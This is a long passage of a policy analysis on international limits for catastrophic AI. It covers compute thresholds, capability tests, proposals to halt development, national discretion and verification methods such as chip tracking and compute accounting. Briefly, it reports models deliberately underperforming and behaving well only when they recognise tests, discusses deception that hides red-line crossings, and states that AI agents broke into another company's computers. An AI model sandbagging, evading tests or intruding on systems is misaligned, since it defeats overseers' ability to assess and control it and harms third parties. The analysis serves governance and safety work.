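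Most published estimates are closer to threefold, but they are very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a yearly fall of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, so the sixfold row in the table is near the top of their range. The same paper cites a rate of 3.22-fold (1.54 to 6.75), based on the cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

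*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a figure of about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete. This method has the advantage of including post-training, the training that developers do after a model's main training run. But one step relies on only two families of models, so the paper advises caution about applying the result more widely.

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The analysis identifies the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, then combines the trends using weights that the analyst chose. A commenter on the post thought sixtyfold was too high, but also thought threefold was too low because it leaves out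 post-training and distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A treaty has to account for distillation because a developer can use it to copy a dangerous capability from a model that already has it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the gain.

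*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 came from two improvements that save more compute the larger the training run. If so, developers with small computers benefit less than the averages imply, and a cap on compute might itself slow the erosion of the limit. But the evidence is partly extrapolated, and nobody has observed how a cap affects research.

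A threshold based on training compute can also miss compute used after training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of about ten by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a developer could train a model below the threshold and recover much of the lost performance by running it for longer on each question.

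To counter erosion, Stauffacher proposes reviewing the compute threshold regularly and pairing it with demonstrated capability. The binding core would apply only to systems that meet both conditions. If a model trained three years from now with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could do what today's most dangerous model does, it would not be covered, because it would fall below the compute threshold. IDAIS instead wants developers to register models above compute *or* capability thresholds. This would cover the smaller model, but someone would have to test many more models to find it.

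*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. Inspectors could test models of several sizes each year, identify the smallest one with a dangerous capability, and set the threshold safely below the compute used to train it. Developers would then know in advance which training runs needed attention, and the threshold would change as the danger changed. It would still lag behind any sudden improvement in training methods.

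### What tests can miss

Recalibration works only if the tests find the danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that tests of dangerous capabilities fail to address unknown ways a system might go wrong. If nobody thinks to test whether a model can talk a technician into disabling a safety system, a good overall score is no evidence that it can't. A low capability score can also mean that the testers gave poor instructions or did not let the model use the right tools. It is therefore much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

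Violations are harder to detect when a model can recognise tests. Researchers have seen models deliberately underperform in experiments, and a model that behaves well only when tested would also pass a behavioural test. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 2% of the tasks it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it believed all of 500 trials were real, testers would expect about 10 violations. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each trial as a test, they would expect only one, with a 37% chance of seeing none.

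The deception line in the IDAIS statement addresses the risk that a system could hide that it has crossed the other lines, which would make them of little use. But inspectors would need a way to detect deception that the system couldn't also fool. They can disguise tests as ordinary work and watch how the system behaves after release, though a more capable system may see through a disguise that worked on an earlier one.

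Existing company thresholds do not settle what to test for either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's threshold for weapons as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and deploy them. Like the sample capability rule, this threshold specifies the users, but it does not define how much help is significant. The evaluation gave Anthropic only 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. One threshold, for the acceleration of AI research, did have a fairly precise number, but Anthropic did not say how it would measure that acceleration.

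### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If inspectors must prove that a model is dangerous, a developer can release it after any inconclusive test. IDAIS puts the burden on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The World Economic Forum suggests a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

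According to the OECD post, developers "probably" cannot prove that today's language models will stay within a red line. Developers don't understand well enough how the models produce their answers. Large numbers of successful trials don't provide that proof either. If a model commits no violations in 3,000 random trials, there is 95% confidence that its true violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But an attacker doesn't pick requests at random and may search for weeks to find one that works.

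Taken strictly, a duty to prove that a system will *never* cross a behavioural line could therefore ban almost every current language model, including those that countries want to use in schools and hospitals. The post accepts that developers might have to rethink their designs, and compares them to nuclear plant operators, who must prove a very low chance of failure even if they don't yet know how to achieve it. The comparison is fair for systems that could cause a disaster on that scale, but most language models are much less dangerous than a reactor.

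A shared limit could avoid some of this by asking developers for evidence they can produce. For biological uplift, a company can pay for a controlled trial and show that people using its model score within 10 percentage points of people using only the internet. Governments can therefore require this proof from developers without stopping ordinary AI. But a company can't show that its model will never seek power, so requiring proof on loss of control may force governments to either accept weak evidence or impose a very broad ban.

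### The case for halting development

Scher and colleagues at MIRI choose the broad ban. Their draft agreement would postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. They say they would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. If a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control everyone who ran it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring than controlling who trains one.

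The draft therefore sets caps far below the other thresholds under discussion:

| Training compute | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on all training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
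| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Stauffacher | Binding core applies if the system also has exceptional capability |

These caps are much easier to apply than a rule against power-seeking. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to establish how much compute went into a model, not what it can do or what its developer intended. But the ban also covers many models that would never have harmed anyone. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

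Compute caps alone would not stop progress for long. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and note that the transformer design behind current language models alone cut it about sevenfold. They fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. Their draft therefore restricts research into more efficient AI, and lets developers above the 10²² threshold use only approved methods. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to monitoring.

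They accept such measures mainly because the possible loss is so large. They argue that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, that researchers don't know how to make a superintelligent system follow human aims, and that nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. In Persuasion, Miotti similarly concludes that an international prohibition is the only solution, and that governments must act before the necessary computers become too small to monitor.

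Even people who want to ban training above a certain amount of compute disagree about the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specify compute thresholds. Scher's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two more, including Miotti's, set it at 10²⁷. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, so a company could be free to train its next model under one proposal and banned from training it under another.

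The obvious objection is that such an agreement is no longer a narrow limit. Stauffacher wants a narrow core and leaves industrial strategy to each country. Under MIRI's draft, a country that wanted to train a large medical model in its own language might need an exemption from an international body, which either the United States or China could veto. MIRI admits that its draft would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

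Supporters can answer that the agreement still has only one purpose and is broad because achieving that purpose requires it. Nuclear agreements also control materials and equipment that have peaceful uses. The strength of this answer depends on how likely we are to lose control of AI and whether tests can warn us in time. If tests can provide that warning, governments could begin with registration and testing, then impose a cap when the warning came. Otherwise, a limit imposed only after AI systems had demonstrated dangerous capabilities would come too late for the danger that worries MIRI most.

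A halt also needs a condition for ending it. Finke finds it still unclear what conditions should determine when countries relax limits on AI development. MIRI's draft suggests several, including years of success in solving AI control problems and a consensus that the methods work, but gives no number or test for any of them. The United States and China could each veto higher caps, so either could keep the halt in place after most other members thought it safe to resume development.

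## Which national choices would stay free, and which cross borders anyway?

A country's freedom depends partly on whether negotiators write a shared limit as a floor or as a ceiling. A floor is a minimum, so every country must be at least that strict and any country may be stricter. Under a ceiling, countries may not be stricter. Suppose a treaty draws the line for weapons uplift at 10 percentage points, as in the sample capability rule above, and two models score 12 and 8:

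| Type of rule | Model that scores 12 | Model that scores 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Every country must block it | Each country decides |
| Ceiling | Each country decides | Every country must allow it |
| Both together | Every country must block it | Every country must allow it |

Shared limits on catastrophic harm need only set a minimum, because the danger to other countries comes from rules that are too lax. A cap on how strict national rules can be is mainly useful for trade, since a company that sells one model in fifty countries would like a guarantee that none of them will add its own test.

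Under a floor, a country can ban what others allow, but only within its own borders. If its government thinks nobody should accept more than 5 points of uplift, it can block the model that scores 8. But a virus that someone designed with that model in a neighboring country could still reach its people. To protect them, the government would have to persuade the other members to lower the shared limit.

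Trade law can make it hard for a country to set stricter rules than the shared minimum. The European Union bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, although international food standards allow most of those hormones. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and put up with retaliatory tariffs. A government that blocked an AI model that had passed the shared test might face a similar complaint, and a small country would find the tariffs harder to withstand.

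An explicit clause would help keep national choices free. For example, Article 2(11) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to adopt laws "more favourable to workers" whose employers use AI. Much of the rest of the Act sets both the minimum and the maximum that national law can require, because its purpose is a single market in which a product that is legal in one member state is legal in all of them.

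### Which national ambitions fit

Stauffacher identifies three ambitions behind "sovereign AI", which he calls infrastructure sovereignty, capability sovereignty and regulatory sovereignty. He is right that a country can own its data centres and still accept a limit on AI help with weapons. But someone could use those data centres for a forbidden training run, so the country would have to accept some reporting or inspection. Stauffacher also admits that his design assumes AI infrastructure will remain civilian, identifiable and stable. But armed forces now use commercial cloud services, and capable models increasingly run on devices outside large data centres.

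Whether a country can train its own models depends mostly on the compute threshold. Apertus, which two Swiss universities released in 2025, has 70 billion weights in its largest version and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, a common way to estimate training compute, gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly a sixteenth of the lowest threshold Stauffacher suggests, so the binding core would not apply to Apertus. MIRI's draft would have forbidden it, because the draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

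A country that wants a good model in its own language therefore has little to fear from a narrow set of shared limits. The limits conflict with the aims of countries that want to match or overtake the leading developers, because a failed test could hold back their best model while a rival outside the treaty released its own.

Stauffacher considers regulatory sovereignty the most direct source of conflicting rules. Yet it is fairly easy to combine with a shared minimum, because each government can still be stricter. The two conflict when a government wants rules lighter than the shared limit for the models it covers.

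### Where countries already differ

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, or use AI to predict from profiling or personality traits alone that a person will commit a crime. In July 2026 legislators added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

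Member states keep some choice even within Article 5. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and each member state decides which of these purposes to allow, if any. In practice, this sets a minimum level of restriction, so a country can refuse the technology altogether but can't let police use it to catch shoplifters.

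China regulates AI companions more strictly than the EU does. These services imitate a person's character and way of talking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the Chinese measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fines reach only about $30,000, but the authorities can also shut a service down.

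The Chinese rules require a provider to notice when a user is in extreme distress and to contact a guardian or emergency contact if the user's life is in danger. A companion app in China must therefore monitor its users' emotions, while an employer in the EU generally may not use AI to read its staff's emotions. A company can easily obey both rules because they apply in different settings. The people most affected by each rule live under the government that made it, so the economic case for a uniform rule is weak.

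Governments can still bring such rules closer together without a binding limit. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, made child-safety commitments in June 2026. These included having chatbots adapt their language to a child's age and moving from isolated national rules towards compatible ones.

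The American preference for lighter rules is harder to reconcile with a shared limit because it extends to frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. A binding weapons test before release would be a kind of preclearance. The United States could keep its light rules on AI companions or copyright, but it would have to accept mandatory preclearance for the few models above the threshold.

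National discretion also lets a government loosen its own rules later. In 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other rights groups, calls the EU "a champion in a race to the bottom". It says pressure from industry and the German government helped win separate treatment for AI in machinery. Supporters of the changes wanted simpler rules and more time to prepare standards. If lobbying can weaken safety rules for factory machines, it could also weaken a national test for weapons risk, which is a good reason to put that test in a treaty.

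### Publishing a model's weights

When a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, people everywhere bear the risk. A country gains little from its own ban because its residents can download the files from abroad. Open weights clearly meet the test for a shared limit if the model could help cause a catastrophe.

The benefits of open models also cross borders. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public goods, since most countries can adapt one for their own languages, farms and clinics for a fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. A blanket ban on open weights would deprive those countries of these benefits, often without making anyone safer.

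Each country can set its own rules for models that pass the test for worst-case misuse. The EU AI Act already exempts many AI systems released under open-source licences, but not those that are high-risk or that engage in a practice banned by Article 5. A country could reasonably choose such an exemption for a tool that sorts invoices.

The test would need a safety margin, because people keep finding ways to make a published model more capable. If experts expect better tools and further training to add 3 points of uplift over the next few years, a model has to score 7 or less on release day to stay within a limit of 10. That estimate could easily be wrong, and a published model can't be recalled if it is.

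### Using a model inside the company that built it

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to write software and run experiments, and releases it in July. If a test were required only before release, the company could use the model untested for six months.

Many existing rules leave a gap for AI that companies develop and use internally. The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. Supplying a system for a company's "own use" counts as putting it into service, so the Act might cover a finished tool that the company's accountants use every day. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that helps researchers build the next one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop and use the technology without offering it to the domestic public, as Digital Watch's *Interim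 Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows. Latham & Watkins think purely internal use would probably also fall outside the new rules on AI companions.

Exempting internal use makes sense for most harms, because an unreleased chatbot has no customers to upset. But a thief can steal an unreleased model, and an AI agent with internet access can attack strangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers even though Hugging Face hadn't installed them. Loss of control could begin inside the company, so a shared limit on it has to apply to internal use as well.

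One solution is to require the weapons and control tests before a company gives the model real work or access to outside networks. Testers have to run the model to test it, so the rule would need an exception for isolated computers. The rule would slow research, and developers would object to that, but they could reduce the delay by testing partly trained versions along the way.

### Military and intelligence systems

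Governments usually exempt their own security services from AI rules. The EU AI Act excludes any system used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company runs it. The Council of Europe's AI convention also makes exceptions for national security.

A military exemption would badly weaken a treaty on catastrophic harm, though it may be harmless in a law about consumer products. Armed forces build weapons to affect people in other countries, and a model trained for an air force could escape control just as one trained for a bank could. A company might also avoid the limit by keeping its most dangerous model for defence customers.

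The shared limit therefore has to bind governments on the few dangers it names, such as biological weapons and AI that can launch nuclear missiles. It can leave most military AI, from supply planning to translation, to each country. Stauffacher includes military misuse in his core of binding rules but suggests a separate, softer process for the use of AI in war. His model is the 2008 Montreux Document, which set out how existing law applies to private military companies. The process would clarify the law on data centres with both civilian and military users, and develop standards for human judgment in choosing targets.

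In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. If a treaty bound only companies, a developer that refused a military request the treaty prohibited might lose the contract to one willing to break the rule.

Governments might accept a prohibition more readily if they could test their own secret systems without foreign inspectors, but self-testing would be much weaker than outside inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Even so, a legal duty, unlike an exemption, gives officers and contractors grounds to refuse an order and other governments grounds to complain if evidence leaks out.

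### Hosting foreign companies' data centres

A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may never learn what its customers do there. If a customer trains a dangerous model, it could harm people in any country, so the host has to make sure that large training runs comply with the shared limit. The host can still decide its own policies on land, taxes, water, electricity and privacy.

A developer could avoid a limit applied to each data centre separately. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer could train one model in three countries, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each. No host country would see a run above the limit, but the model would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The limit therefore has to count compute for each model, which means that host countries must ask data centre customers what they are training and share the answers with one another. The Corfu Channel ruling covers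 only what a state knowingly allows, so a host country that never asks can claim it didn't know.

The company's home government should have a duty too. Otherwise a company could escape the limit by moving its training to a country outside the treaty. The EU AI Act offers a partial model, since it covers foreign providers when people in the EU use their systems' output. That works for a foreign chatbot, but a training run has no output until someone uses the model. The home government would have to regulate what its companies do abroad, which other countries sometimes resent.

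Hosting data centres can also endanger the host country and its neighbours. Stauffacher describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in 2026, which the attackers justified by saying the computers supported an enemy's military operations. The damage interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. He recommends spreading infrastructure across more countries to protect civilians from wars their countries are not fighting. But inspectors would then have more places to check, so a government may have to choose between resilience and easier oversight.

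### The human-rights objection

People suffer under some of the national choices that would stay free. The Chinese rules that protect children from virtual partners also forbid AI companions from generating content that "violates socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", which is Chinese officials' term for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's version. A treaty that promised each country full control over content rules would leave both the child protections and the censorship in place. A government might even cite that promise when others criticised its censorship.

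Democracies use this freedom too. EDRi and its partners object that EU law still allows emotion recognition in policing and migration, and point out that European companies can develop AI systems they may not sell in the EU and export them to other countries. Those exports cross borders even when governments use the systems to repress people only within their own country.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wants governments to address both existential risk from AI and its other harms. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that he called on countries that host AI to agree on red lines and independent verification. He also asked them to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. A week later, he urged states and companies to govern frontier models on the basis of international human rights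 law, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

Supporters of a short list can reply that human rights treaties would still bind the states that have joined them. Leaving a choice to each country would mean only that the AI treaty added no further duty. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), a UN report of June 2026 sets out states' existing obligations at every stage of an AI system's life.

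This reply is legally sound, but it offers little comfort to someone living under surveillance. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. Governments that have joined can ignore the findings of its monitoring committee, which cannot punish them.

The other reply is that demands about surveillance could drive away the countries whose participation matters most. If China refused to join a limit on engineered viruses, some of the world's most capable developers would be outside it. This is a good reason to leave out domestic surveillance, but any powerful government could get any subject removed by threatening to quit the talks, and several would gladly remove military AI. So negotiators have to decide which omissions would defeat the treaty's purpose. Leaving out military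 AI would expose every other country to the catastrophes the treaty is meant to prevent, while leaving out domestic surveillance would not.

The fear of losing members is a much weaker argument against a clause saying that nothing in the treaty reduces or excuses any duty under human rights law. Participants at a Geneva meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) wanted something stronger, an explicit recognition that this law applies to AI. Governments have already accepted similar language. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution affirming that people's rights need protection throughout the life of AI systems. The clause would stop a government from using the AI treaty as an excuse for neglecting those duties, though it wouldn't free anyone from surveillance. The EU also doesn't need a treaty to ban the exports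 that EDRi describes.

The treaty's safety rules could make surveillance worse. To stop people from using AI to design weapons, a government might require companies to identify every user and store every conversation, and then search those records for dissidents. Because the new treaty would have created the records, its drafters could not leave this problem to human rights treaties. They would need to limit what companies collect and forbid governments from using the data for anything except the dangers on the shared list.

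## Who would check compliance and act on a breach?

A country that accepts a shared limit will want to know whether the other members are keeping it and what will happen if one stops. Stauffacher doesn't name anyone to check compliance or act on a breach. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how both could be done through jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies a country's regulation of AI, not each company or model. Two of the paper's twelve authors were at Microsoft, a company the scheme would affect.

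### Certifying countries instead of companies

The proposal has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for frontier models, and a group of them sets up an International AI Organization (IAIO).
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The IAIO audits the country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
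4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country.
5. They may also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The import rule covers more than chatbots. If a carmaker used a navigation model trained in an uncertified country, certified countries would turn its cars away. But a customs officer cannot tell which model a car contains by looking at it, and software can cross a border without passing through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to improve before they worked well for software.

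Punishing a violator costs money, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that kept importing from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. To avoid enforcing the restrictions, it would have to persuade other members to change the rules. They cite research finding that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments attach such penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

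### Lessons from aviation, shipping and banking

Trager and colleagues borrow the design from three international bodies that audit governments but leave the penalties to others:

| Body | What it checks | Who acts on a bad result | What the country risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a government oversees its airlines, airports and crews | Aviation authorities in other countries | Its airlines may lose access to large markets |
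| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a government applies the shared shipping rules | Port authorities in other countries | Ports may detain its ships, refuse them or subject them to costly inspections |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether laws against money laundering exist and work | Governments and banks in other countries | A place on a "grey" or "black" list, which can make foreign payments slower and dearer |

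ICAO publishes how far each country meets its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration also makes its own assessment, and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the government's oversight is inadequate. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licensing rules are at least as strict as ICAO's. Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai.

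The FATF offers the most useful lesson for AI because it examines results as well as laws. Its assessors judge each country against eleven outcomes, so a government can't pass just by copying a good law. IAIO auditors could similarly check whether the regulator has ever delayed a model's release, and whether its staff can run the weapons test without the developer's help.

In aviation, a country that turns away a badly maintained aircraft protects its own people from it, but refusing imports from a country with a careless AI developer does not keep out an engineered virus or an AI agent that has escaped onto the internet. For the dangers on the shared list, loss of market access is mostly a punishment, so it works only if the threat of it changes the careless country's behaviour before any harm occurs.

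### How much domestic law would change

Certification suits national discretion because the IAIO would check whether a country meets the shared minimum, and the country would choose how to meet it. One government might license developers, while another might give an existing ministry the power to block a release. The audit would not cover rules on copyright, privacy and schools.

The standards could still become quite demanding. Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible version, that countries license developers of models above about 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus would have needed a licence, even though the model is far below Stauffacher's threshold. Trager and colleagues also present certification as a way to reduce algorithmic bias, an issue Stauffacher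 would leave to each country. A treaty on catastrophic harm would therefore have to restrict auditors to checking the shared limits.

Having each government oversee its own companies also protects commercial and military secrets. Foreign inspectors at a leading developer might learn its training methods, whereas an IAIO auditor would mostly deal with the national regulator. Some secrets would still affect what the standards should be. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO would need to lower its compute threshold, but the company's government might not want rivals to know why. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reason, though other members would find the recommendation less persuasive.

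Small countries may lack the staff to regulate a frontier developer or a large data centre. The IAIO could inspect companies for these countries if they asked, while their own courts and ministries kept the power to punish violations. That would make joining cheaper, and other members might trust the IAIO's findings more than a small country's own report.

The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, on the grounds that military arms control will be slower and harder. But a shared limit on engineered viruses has to bind armies too, so the treaty would need a separate way to check that armies comply.

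Neither leading AI power has a regulator that would easily pass an audit. In the United States, it is unclear which agency should judge whether companies are keeping their safety commitments, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Officials review some models before release, but De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep the framework for these reviews secret. She proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, as American export rules have long done for encryption. An international auditor would need to know at least those thresholds.

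According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, China has extensive rules, but several agencies share responsibility for them. Many of the best technical experts work in research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. The commentary also puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

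### Ways to check what developers are doing

Auditing a regulator shows whether it could catch a violation, but members need direct evidence to know whether one has happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available methods, assuming that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart were both at MIRI and had good reason to want verification to succeed, yet they conclude that the vast majority of the methods need years of research.

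| Method | What it can detect | How intrusive it is | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips that have left their declared location | Low for remote checks, higher for visits | People can count chips now; secure remote checks need tamper-resistant hardware |
| Data-centre monitoring | A large training run on known chips | High if monitors see the code, lower with limits on connections | Parts exist, but not a system that two rivals would trust |
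| Declarations | Gaps between reported chips, customers and computing time | Low | Countries could begin at once, but a declaration alone proves little |
| Inspections | Missing chips, disconnected cameras, false declarations | High | The methods exist, but no international AI inspectorate does |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, rigged tests, orders to hide results | Moderate for companies, potentially dangerous for staff | Yes, with uneven legal protection |
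| National intelligence | Undeclared sites, secret purchases, deliberate cheating | High, but needs no consent | Yes, though governments often can't reveal the evidence |

Chip tracking could start with inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through their narrow supply chain than search for secret data centres, because developers may be able to spread a training run across many sites. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to signals from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, allowing for the trip both ways. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret digital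 key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could reply from another machine.

Knowing where chips are does not show what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest compute accounting, in which a data centre declares how it used its chips and inspectors check enough of the record to rule out a forbidden run. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in a computing facility that both sides trust, but no such facility exists yet.

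The accounts would have to be very complete. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 160,000 chip-weeks (a chip-week is one chip running for one week). A data centre with 10,000 chips has 520,000 chip-weeks a year. If inspectors verify 95% of its work, the remaining 26,000 chip-weeks are far too few for such a run. But ten data centres of that size would have 260,000 unverified chip-weeks, which is more than enough if the country can link the centres.

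One remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers users mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still run a model for users but would be of little use in a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to check that nobody had added a cable. They also favour a secure processor beside each AI chip that could record the chip's work and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and technicians could then fit it to existing chips.

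Members would need a different check for the weapons test, because a developer could submit a safer model than the one it uses. Secure hardware can confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and can run the test without showing the developer the questions or showing the testers the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this hardware soon but doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the test could still miss the danger.

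Employees can reveal things that chips don't record, such as an order to make a model look weaker before a test. Suppose a secret project has 200 staff and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 87%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. Whistleblowing therefore constrains open societies more than repressive ones, which could make an agreement that relied on it look unfair to the United States. American whistleblower protection is incomplete. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be large majorities in Congress for protecting AI whistleblowers, but is less sure of this than of support for stricter chip export controls.

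Intelligence agencies can look for what a government is hiding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, began to consider material from national agencies after the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. To protect sources, it let only a few staff see the material and had them sign confidentiality agreements. It also kept the ability to judge for itself whether the material was true. Trager and colleagues recommend similar procedures for the IAIO. Checking the material independently would be very important, because a government could use a false accusation to have a rival's AI industry cut off from world markets.

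A lack of political trust may hinder monitoring more than a lack of technology. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, although they think rival powers could share an interest in safe systems. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. An agreement needed soon would therefore have to be more intrusive than one countries had spent several years preparing for.

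### Auditing how developers work

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a model is safe. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the required tests before giving a model access to outside networks, even if the auditor can't establish that the model will never seek power. But a developer could follow every required step and still build a dangerous model, so process audits can't replace limits on the result.

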